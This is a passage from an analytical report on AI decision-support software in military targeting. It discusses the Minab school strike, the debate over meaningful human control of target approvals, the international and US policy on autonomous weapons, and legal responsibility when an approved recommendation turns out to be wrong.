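| Commanders had acted on the alert about old data | A recent image would probably have shown the playground |
| The civilian-harm team had reviewed the site | Uncertain, according to the officials themselves |
| Maven had compared the file with other sources | It might have sent an alert, if it had access to them |
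| Staff had compiled the same list by hand | The old entry could still have led to the strike, but staff would have had more time to question it |

#### The United Nations findings and the remaining disputes

A fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council reported on 17 September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack on the school, amounting to a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. It found no evidence of military use of the school. The alerts that CNN describes would matter to any claim about what commanders knew.

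The mission's report is not legally binding. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the State Department gives the report's findings no credibility. President Trump has said that nobody will ever be able to say what happened, but he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike.

Sources also disagree about the intended target. Early reports, such as KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, said the strike was meant for a nearby Guard facility. The UN experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. These claims could both be true if the database recorded the school as one of the base's buildings, since the missiles would then have hit the building the planners chose. But the mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence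 that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That would make the strike partly an attack on a person, based on recent information. The anonymous American officials do not mention this intelligence.

American forces normally assess an important strike in three stages, and the third is a full review of the satellite images and other intelligence. This review is one of the usual ways to resolve such questions, but it had not begun for Minab by early July. Three sources told Cohen that commanders had never ordered it. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with those involved in the strike, while other officers were still choosing targets in Iran and could have learned from them.

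### Ukraine and the value of speed

The strongest argument for faster decisions comes from Ukraine. Its forces use Delta, the shared map described earlier, and artillery programs such as GIS Arta, which sends a target's position to the guns best placed to hit it. Ukrainian officials and developers say that such tools have cut the time from finding a target to attacking it from hours to minutes. In 2022 The Times of London reported that GIS Arta had cut the process from about 20 minutes to one.

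People usually still choose the targets. A drone crew or observer reports a vehicle, the software shares the report and suggests a weapon, and a commander decides whether to fire. Some drones can lock on to a target the pilot has selected and steer themselves over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. Without the link, the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian car drives up beside the target.

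Speed can make a strike on a moving target more accurate as well as more likely. If the delay falls from 20 minutes to five, the area that the vehicle in the earlier example could have reached shrinks from 314 square kilometres to about 20. A commander who decides within five minutes therefore has better information, provided that the vehicle was identified correctly. The school in Minab was the opposite case, since waiting another day would have done little harm and would have allowed someone to look at a new image.

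No public inquiry appears to have tested the Ukrainian claims. The reported times come from people who build, use or promote the systems, and they seldom say when timing starts or whether a figure is an average or the best case. Like most countries at war, Ukraine also keeps secret much of its information about failed or mistaken strikes. The reports therefore support the claim that the software saves time, but they contain almost nothing about how often it leads crews to the wrong target.

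### Mechanisms without rates

These cases show that people can overlook correct data, trust a wrong label, misunderstand which mode a system is in, or assume that silence means a check has taken place. They do not show how common these errors are, because investigators examine mistakes that kill many civilians but not most other events.

Successes are especially hard to find in public records. The captain of USS Sides judged Flight 655 correctly, but the public knows this only because another ship shot the airliner down. The anomalies that Maven's new functions reportedly caught may have saved lives, but there is no published count of them or of the false alarms. When an analyst notices a playground and removes a school from a target list, the near miss usually leaves no public record. Civil aviation addresses this problem by collecting confidential reports of near misses, as NASA has done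 for American pilots and controllers since 1976, but military targeting has no public equivalent.

Even for Patriot, where the number of sorties is known, the error rate can only be estimated roughly. Two aircraft were lost in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but many of those sorties never came near a Patriot battery, and there is no record of how many aircraft would have been shot down by crews who relied less on the software. For the first day in Iran, one wrongful strike among 1,000 targets would mean an error rate of at least 0.1 per cent. The true rate could be many times higher, because outsiders have examined few of the other strikes.

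A force could estimate its error rate by investigating a random sample of its strikes, including those that nobody had complained about. If investigators examined 300 and found no wrongful ones, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, which would still allow for up to 130 wrongful strikes in 13,000. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without such assessments a force cannot know whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. In his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can produce the same errors faster. He said armed forces seldom ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so developers seldom supply them.

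## Does a person's approval amount to meaningful human control?

American officers reviewed the target list that included the school in Minab, and Israeli officers told Yuval Abraham that they approved people whom Lavender had marked. Both cases had a human in the loop, but it is harder to say whether the officers had meaningful human control. That standard requires real and not merely formal control over the use of force, and it has no agreed definition.

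### Where the term comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. A memo it wrote for diplomats that November set out three requirements. People who plan an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects and why the system suggested a particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The memo concerned autonomous weapons, but a person needs to know why a system suggested a target even when the system can only make suggestions.

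Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They expected most people to accept that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is happening, does not have substantive control. Starting from these two claims, they concluded that control needs predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

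The paper's claim about the fire button settles only the extreme case, in which a person approves without any understanding and so has no control. Most approvals involve more understanding than that but less than a full investigation of the target would give, and the paper does not specify how much is enough.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a driver having a seizure doesn't control the car, even with both hands on the wheel, because the driver wouldn't brake if a child ran into the road.

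Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to people and machines working together, and proposed two conditions. One of them, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to check is to change a fact that ought to matter, such as whether a clinic has moved into the army store being targeted, and see whether the strike still goes ahead.

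Tracing requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be able to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and must recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Approval is not part of either condition. Suppose 100 of a system's candidate sites have civilians inside, and their presence rules out an attack. In one arrangement, a careful operator refuses 60 of these sites and approves the other 40. In another, software checks every candidate site against civilian records and removes 90 of the 100, and the operator approves every site that remains, including the other 10.

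| Arrangement | Sites the software removes | Sites the operator refuses | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operator, no software check | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Software check, operator approves everything | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Software check and careful operator | 90 | 6 | 4 |

The arrangement with the inattentive operator tracks the relevant reasons better than the one with the careful operator, although the inattentive operator's approval contributes nothing. Using both works best, though the last row optimistically assumes that the ten sites the software missed are no harder for the operator to recognise than the others.

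Tracing can fail even when the results are good. In the second arrangement, the operator doesn't understand why any site is on the list, so the outcome has to be traced to someone else, if it can be traced to anyone. A developer may know how often the software check fails but know nothing about the town where the commander plans to use it, while the commander may know the town but believe the check is almost perfect. In that case, many people took part in the attack and several approved it, but none understood enough to meet the tracing condition.

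### What the operator would need

An operator's approval adds to human control only if the operator could have reached a different answer for good reasons. For an operator who has to approve a ranked list of 40 targets, this leads to four requirements.

The operator needs enough time for the check that could change the answer. If opening the evidence, comparing it with a recent image and asking one question takes 12 minutes, the list takes a full eight-hour shift:

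40 × 12 = 480 minutes

In two hours, the operator can properly check only ten of the 40 targets. The other 30 approvals may still be correct, but that depends on whoever prepared the list. The unit could send ten targets instead of 40, or record that nobody rechecked the rest.

The operator needs information that could count against the strike, as well as the software's label and score. Article 36's list from 2013 is a reasonable minimum, but it should also include the age of the evidence. An accurate explanation of why the software proposed the school in Minab might have been only that a database listed it as a military site.

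Refusing must be a real option, which means it must stop the attack and must not harm the operator's career. An interface can offer a refuse button while the organisation around it makes refusal pointless. Suppose that each officer refuses 60 per cent of wrongful targets, but that staff can take a refused target to a second officer and then a third. If the officers judge independently, the chance that all three refuse is

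0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

A check that would have stopped 60 per cent of wrongful attacks now stops about 22 per cent. A refusal should therefore stand until somebody produces new evidence, and the next officer should see the reasons for the refusal.

Finally, the operator needs to know what the software searched for, which sources it could not read, what it ranked the targets by and what it left out, but does not need to understand its code. An operator who doesn't know that the software ranked targets by military value might assume that the top target is the most certain, even when it has the weakest evidence. Similarly, if the file mentions no schools, the operator needs to know whether the software found none or didn't look for them.

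The requirements can be divided among several people. An analyst could examine the evidence while the commander weighs the military value against the expected civilian harm. But tracing fails if the analyst's doubts don't reach the commander, as may have happened when an analyst recorded the changes in Minab in a separate system. Meeting all four requirements doesn't guarantee success either, because people in experiments still followed wrong advice when they had time and contrary evidence. An armed force would therefore have to measure how often its operators refuse when they should.

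### Control, judgment or fixed limits

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control". The best argument for this is that control over a machine has no value in itself. A pilot who aims an unguided bomb by hand controls more of the attack than one who launches a guided missile, but the missile is more likely to hit the intended target. The American delegation argued in a 2018 paper for the international talks on autonomous weapons that the aim should be for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

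People can also exercise judgment well before an attack. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, gives the example of Aegis, the Vincennes's defence system, which has four levels of autonomy. A commander can choose more autonomy for one kind of threat and require human decisions for another, depending on where the ship is and what might attack it. The commander's judgment then affects every engagement, even though the commander does not make each decision.

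The American standard is less useful for decision support because it sets no minimum level of judgment. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target could call that appropriate to the pace of the war, and nothing in the standard would prove the officer wrong. The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive did not resolve this, and an official quoted by the Department of Defense described it as "a clarification, not a major change".

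The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, wants binding limits instead. It asks states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In 2021 it suggested restricting the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the presence of civilians, with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. The case for this approach is that people can check such limits in advance. It is easier to establish that a weapon broke a rule against operating in towns than that its operator exercised too little judgment, which is a matter of opinion.

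As they stand, these limits would hardly affect decision support. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover Lavender, because an officer approved each name. But commanders could set similar limits on what a target list may contain. They could cap the number of targets a day and exclude people whom software has identified only by a score, buildings that no sensor has observed in the past day, and anything within a fixed distance of a home. Software can enforce these limits even when the operator is tired, but only as well as the data allow. For example, a rule against strikes near schools would not have protected a school that the database listed as part of a base.

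### Moving control into the design

Some writers think people should exercise most of their control when they design the system. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, made this case in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He imagines soldiers who know only that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Any white van they see could contain explosives or a family, so they look for clues in its movements, its timing and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if these clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, developers could in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for a decision to kill.

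The usual reply is that every battle is different, so no model can have enough relevant training data. Santoro answers that a situation too new for a model with extensive data is also likely to be too new for one frightened person with a few seconds to decide. He adds that any rule for attacking vans has to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. That is a policy question, and he thinks senior leaders should settle it beforehand through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that the answer doesn't depend on who is on duty.

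Under his proposal, operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, instead of overruling individual recommendations. He would also extend accountability to engineers, procurement officers and senior leaders, with different consequences for honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

The argument is persuasive for an incoming missile, when an operator has seconds to act and no information that the system lacks. Santoro explicitly limits his criticism of human override to operators in that position. But decision support is often used for planned attacks, where people have time to learn more. An officer with an afternoon to consider building 114 can send a drone, call an analyst or ask why people are queuing at the door. The officer can then judge the target using facts that the system's design could not have contained.

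Monitoring the whole system also protects individual targets poorly. Suppose that a system proposes 40 strikes a day and that its share of wrongful strikes rises from 2 to 10 per cent, or four a day. If investigators examine five random strikes each day, the chance that they find at least one wrongful strike on a given day is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

On average, the investigators would need about two and a half days to find the first wrongful strike, and about ten would have taken place by then. A single finding would not prove that the system had become worse, because at the old error rate the investigators would find one on about one day in ten.

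Placing control in the design also requires a careful design process, and the evidence that the Pentagon has one is mixed. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten AI projects about six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon had set out in a 2021 memo. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, KJZZ reports. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the tenets are guidance rather than binding instructions. Still, the uncertainty about monitoring matters because Santoro's proposal gives that task to operators.

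### Is the final approval worth having?

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher who has advised on AI ethics, doubts that having a human in the loop is always beneficial. Her simplest argument, an empirical one, is that safety is no reason to require a person to approve each target if the weapon harms fewer civilians without that approval. As an earlier example showed, an operator who rejects too many good recommendations can do more harm than good, at least when rejecting a good recommendation is as serious as approving a bad one.

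Davidovic's argument about testing applies more directly to decision support. Developers test these systems together with their operators, and when the two perform badly together, they often adjust the training or the display until operators give the "right" answer. She imagines testers who distrust correct recommendations whenever the target is next to an object that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the distracting information from the screen, and the testers agree with the software. She asks how much control operators still have over a system that developers have adjusted to secure their agreement.

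A numerical example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose 100 test cases have a bus-shaped object beside the target, and in five of them it really is a school bus. When testers can see the object, they refuse all five of those strikes but also 40 of the 95 legitimate ones, so they are right in 60 cases. When the developers hide the object, the testers approve every strike, and accuracy rises from 60 to 95 per cent even though they now approve all five attacks beside a school bus. Developers can reduce this danger by including enough cases in which the software is wrong and by reporting wrongful approvals separately from wrongful refusals.

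Davidovic also questions whether approving each target is morally different from drawing a box on a map and defining which targets a weapon may attack inside it. She sees no significant difference if the information is equally good. For people and vehicles, it usually won't stay equally good for long. An operator who approves one target can look at what surrounds it at that moment, while a definition written in the morning also covers a van that arrives in the afternoon. This difference is one of fact rather than principle, so it fits her view that the answer depends on what works. She worries that an illusion of control distracts armed forces from better safeguards, including the choice not to use AI for some tasks, but she does not conclude that they should remove people whenever they can.

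Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, shares some of these doubts but keeps meaningful human control as the goal. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop assessing AI by whether a human is in or on the loop, because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. He compares it to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The same driver is in the loop if the process includes steering and choosing when to use the system, but on the loop if it includes only speed and distance.

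A ranked list has the same problem. The operator who approves a strike is in the loop for that strike but may have had no part in building the list. DiNapoli also objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of human involvement. It draws attention away from earlier decisions and encourages policymakers to add a person at the end and consider the problem solved.

He thinks the Pentagon already applies something like meaningful human control, but through scattered rules that leave a gap where AI helps develop targets. He would apply one standard to target development, selection and engagement, so that it also covers decision support. He seems right about where control can fail. The loop terms are still useful for a narrower purpose, because an operator has to know whether silence will stop an attack or let it continue.

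### Why the weapons talks leave decision support out

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks concern weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A system that waits for an operator's approval does not fit that description, so decision support mostly falls outside the talks.

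If a developer adds an approval button to an autonomous weapon, the system may no longer count as one, even if the operator has only a few seconds and no evidence. Negotiators could close this gap by defining human intervention with conditions such as those above for time, information and refusal. That would bring much more military software into the talks, and states that already disagree about autonomous weapons would probably find it harder to reach a deal.

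Public opinion also focuses on full autonomy. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people about six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Each set of three included one use that supported a human decision, one that kept a human in the loop and one that was fully autonomous. The survey took place in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

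Support for military AI was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to support it, but their objection had little connection with their views on military AI in general. Believing that AI is beneficial was the strongest predictor of support. People who saw more risk in AI also tended to support its military use more, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues expected. They may have considered it a strategic necessity.

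These results suggest that governments would face more public resistance to removing the operator than to leaving the operator less able to check the machine. The survey's six uses differ in how much authority people give the machine, but not in how well the remaining person can check it. The survey therefore can't show whether people would still accept lethal decision support if they knew an operator spent 20 seconds on each target.

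The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Its description of military AI includes decision support systems. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce automation bias. But it is not legally binding, and it sets no minimum for the time or evidence an operator must have.

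### The Geneva conference and the UN vote

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the Red Cross described the resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject had similar support, with 152 states voting for it in December 2023. Such resolutions show what most governments want but do not bind them.

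The treaty's review conference met in Geneva the following month and decided by consensus, so a few opponents could block what the majority wanted. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" a pact instead.

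The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal status. The group could recommend a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

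The experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. Drafts they discussed in 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American preference for judgment with the campaigners' preference for control. The phrase has the same weakness as "appropriate levels of human judgment" unless the instrument explains what a given context requires. Even demanding requirements would apply only to weapons that the instrument defines as autonomous, so they would protect people from hurried approvals only if that definition included systems with nominal human involvement.

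### The American directive and its missing update

The most important national rule under revision is the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, allowed 90 days for the update, and that period ended on 3 September. The new version must account for the rapid development of AI, respect the chain of command and operational authorities, and fit the memorandum's policy of adopting AI faster.

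No update appears to have become public by early December, which would make the 2023 version the latest public text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with its April targeting doctrine.

The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That definition is closer to Santoro's supervision of the whole system than to an informed decision about each attack. The memorandum sets no standard for human judgment in targeting, although the classified annex it calls for might.

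It also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and "associated guidance". That guidance apparently included a framework, quoted by DiNapoli, that barred agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* as well as executing a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Because it covered "informing", the framework was a rare example of a rule that required human involvement in decision support. Other rules on nuclear weapons may still have the same effect.

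Outside pressure on the armed forces to keep human control may also weaken. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command instead of with external regulators. It adds that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, although the White House text allows temporary waivers. A supplier that insisted on human approval as a condition of use could therefore lose its contracts, which leaves the Pentagon to decide whether to require that approval.

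Congress has kept a limited role through a section of its 2026 defence act that deals with notification when the Pentagon waives requirements of the directive (U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). Notification can alert lawmakers to an autonomous weapon exempted from a senior review, but not to a program that only recommends targets, because such a program doesn't need that review and therefore needs no waiver.

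Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans a new command to bring the services' drone programmes together and begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to NDTV, the April targeting doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. An updated directive could provide them for decision support if it covered software that recommends targets and stated what an operator must know, and have time to do, before an approval counts as human judgment.

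## Who is legally responsible when an approved recommendation is wrong?

Suppose an armed force still uses the original, badly designed request for building 114. The building is now a clinic, but the force's database lists it as military storage because someone saw soldiers there in March 2017, and the system nominates it for attack. The operator sees the words "military storage" and a confidence score of 94 per cent, and approves within a minute. The commander, who has a list of 40 approved targets, orders the strike, which kills twelve patients and staff.

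Who is responsible depends on which body of law applies. The operator may have been careless without committing a war crime, and the state may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. Marta Bo found no war crimes prosecutions over autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting (*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, 2025), so lawyers have to reason from treaties and older cases.

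### What counts as checking a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

The commander clearly decided on this attack. The operator's role is less certain, but giving an approval that puts a building on a strike list looks like part of the planning. There is also a duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack, which the United Kingdom reads as applying only to people with the authority and practical ability to do so. An operator with a working cancel button would have this duty, but one whose refusals another officer could overrule might not.

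"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, according to SIPRI (2022), a report on responsibility for autonomous weapons from a peace research institute in Stockholm. A drone could have reached building 114 in 18 minutes, the aircraft was available all afternoon, and the building would still have been there after the delay. The commander would struggle to show that another look was not feasible. If soldiers had been about to fire rockets from the site, a much quicker check might have been enough.

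The software had only matched an image to a database entry, so the armed force could not accurately answer that the software had already verified the target. Nothing had checked the building's current use, which decides whether an attack is lawful. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser in the Red Cross's legal division, argued more generally at a 2023 conference that a program's output is only a technical stand-in that supports a legal judgment and can never be equivalent to one (Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*).

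How far people may rely on software also depends on the target. SIPRI suggests that technical indicators may be more reliable for objects that are military by nature, such as a base, than for a bridge or building that becomes a target through its location or use. An ordinary building that an army uses for storage is in the second group, because it stops being a target when the army moves out.

Nobody in a large headquarters can recheck everything, and the law does not require it. A common standard is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. An operator whose superiors had said that the database was current could fairly rely on it, at least until something on the screen gave reason to doubt it. The commander has less of an excuse if anyone at headquarters could have found the public map showing the clinic.

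The duty also covers how a force organises its intelligence. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, but that a few failures do not prove the precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. A force that never checks a sample of its own strikes would find it hard to show that its precautions work that often.

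The Protocol also requires people to presume, in cases of doubt, that a person or a building normally used by civilians is civilian. States disagree about how much doubt triggers this presumption and whether it binds states that have not joined the Protocol. The operator had no doubt about building 114 because the screen left out everything that might have caused it, so the presumption would have done little to protect the building.

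On these facts, the commander probably breached the duty to verify, but that breach is not in itself a war crime. As SIPRI points out, war crimes provisions do not punish a failure to take precautions, although a court may treat such a failure as evidence that the person meant to attack civilians.

### Why an honest mistake is usually not a war crime

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can punish someone who intentionally directs an attack against civilians. Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires intent and knowledge. Knowledge of a fact, such as a building's civilian status, means being aware of it. A prosecutor would have to prove that the operator or commander knew there were civilians in the building and meant to attack them.

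The operator believed that the building was a store. Lawyers call this a mistake of fact, and it defeats the charge because the operator lacked the required state of mind. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, explains that under the ICC's rules the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable. An operator who trusted the score for a foolish reason would still have a defence. However, judges may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was sincere, so the system's log could be the decisive evidence. If it showed that the operator had opened the drone image of people queuing at the door, the claim of an honest mistake would be much weaker.

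One proposal would treat "wilfully blind" operators as knowing what they chose not to find out. This would cover an operator who suspected that building 114 was a clinic and closed the map to avoid confirming it. Coco notes that no ICC judgment has adopted this reading. Even if one did, the prosecutor would still have to prove that the operator intended civilians to be the object of the attack.

A charge of causing excessive civilian harm would also fail. That crime covers attacks on lawful targets, but the accused must have known that the harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. The ICC's rules require the accused to have actually made that judgment. Someone who thought the building held only ammunition would not have made it, because they expected no civilian deaths.

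A close precedent is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which also began with wrong information in a database. The ICTY committee advised against a criminal investigation. It thought that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to blame senior leaders because another agency had misinformed them. On that reasoning, neither the operator nor the commander in the hypothetical case would be prosecuted.

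A criminal court also can't combine what different people knew. Suppose an analyst had recorded the clinic in a separate file, as reportedly happened with the school in Minab. Neither the analyst nor the commander would meet the whole test, because the analyst gave no order and the commander who did was unaware of the clinic. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) calls this a responsibility gap, because when a person relies on an algorithm, no human may have the state of mind the crime requires.

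Approval by exception would make prosecution even harder. If the system had attacked building 114 because nobody pressed "cancel" within 30 seconds, the prosecutor would have to show that failing to stop an attack can count as launching one. The Rome Statute has no general rule on this because the delegates who negotiated it couldn't agree on one. Bo still expects such omissions to become central, since people increasingly supervise attacks instead of carrying them out.

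### The dispute over recklessness

Most disagreement concerns people who see a risk and take it anyway. Common law countries call this recklessness. Many European systems have a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harmful result and accepts that it may happen. The table shows how much legal responsibility depends on the operator's state of mind.

| The operator's state of mind | ICC | Additional Protocol I, as the Yugoslavia tribunal read it | National law that punishes negligence |
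|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a clinic | War crime | War crime | Crime |
| Realised it might be a clinic and approved anyway | Disputed, probably no crime | Possibly a war crime | Probably a crime |
| Never considered the possibility, though a careful person would have | No crime | No crime | Possibly a crime |
| Checked carefully and was still wrong | No crime | No crime | No crime |

The Protocol punishes attacks on civilians committed "wilfully". The Red Cross's commentary says this includes recklessness, and the Yugoslavia tribunal agreed in cases about the shelling and sniping of civilians. The Rome Statute's wording is narrower, and many scholars conclude that it excludes recklessness. An ICC chamber ruled in 2009 that the accused must be close to certain of the result. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads the court's later *Katanga* case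 as confirming this strict approach. But the judges in that case also treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent, so intent may be a little easier to prove than the definition suggests.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argued that the crime of attacking civilians should include some kinds of risk-taking, because criminal law ought to cover someone who knowingly accepts a risk of killing civilians in an AI-supported attack. If only intent counts, a commander can ignore a known software fault and remain innocent as long as they hope it won't matter this time.

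Bo sees a limit to this solution. The Asser Institute's summary of her article, *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC statute* (2021), explains that even the lower standard would often not be met when people work with AI, because the technology changes what they perceive. Recklessness requires a person to notice a risk, and automation bias stops people from noticing it. The operator who trusts the software most is therefore the hardest to convict. A prosecutor would have a better chance against a commander who had read a test report on outdated records and changed nothing.

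Reports of Lavender's error rate have led to a bolder argument. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, contend that a force that uses a system with a known error rate of about 10 per cent accepts the virtual certainty of attacking unlawful targets. In their view this makes the state responsible, and individuals too where the attacks amount to war crimes. If each of the commander's 40 targets had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be

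1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.985

That is close to the certainty the ICC requires, but only for the list as a whole. For building 114 alone, the chance was 10 per cent. The argument succeeds only if a court treats the list as one attack, and courts more often examine each strike separately.

It also has to explain why other known failure rates are not criminal. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, gives the example of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. The soldier who launched it is not guilty, even though the army knew that some missiles would fail. Heller concludes that gaps in accountability count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than those that already exist with human soldiers. Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable either, and that armed forces may use the word "mistake" to hide failures throughout the targeting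 process. Her reply fits building 114 well. Unlike a missile that fails at random, the record nobody had checked since 2017 was a problem the force could have found by looking.

National law can go further than the ICC. Some states punish negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Coco thinks negligence offences may help hold operators with automation bias responsible and may be worth considering, perhaps with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. But he gives priority to training operators, and also suggests making them explain in full why they approved a target. A negligence offence could, however, punish an operator for a mistake caused by a screen someone else designed.

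In practice, a careless attacker is more likely to face discipline than a trial. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook it for a building the Taliban had seized. The US military found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but said this was not a war crime because they had not intended to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

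### When commanders answer for others

The commander ordered the strike on building 114, so a prosecutor would normally charge the commander directly and would again have to prove intent and knowledge. Command responsibility is a separate basis for charging commanders who failed to control their forces.

Command responsibility has a lower mental requirement. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the crimes resulted from their failure to control those forces properly. The commander must have known about the crimes, or should have known, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, stop or report them. The doctrine would fit if operators had been deliberately approving strikes on clinics and the commander had received repeated complaints without acting on them.

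Command responsibility does not fit the invented case because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and the operator made an honest mistake. On the prevailing view, the software cannot count as the subordinate either, because a subordinate must be a human being who can form intent and stand trial. A commander can warn, retrain or prosecute a lieutenant, but can only reconfigure a program or switch it off.

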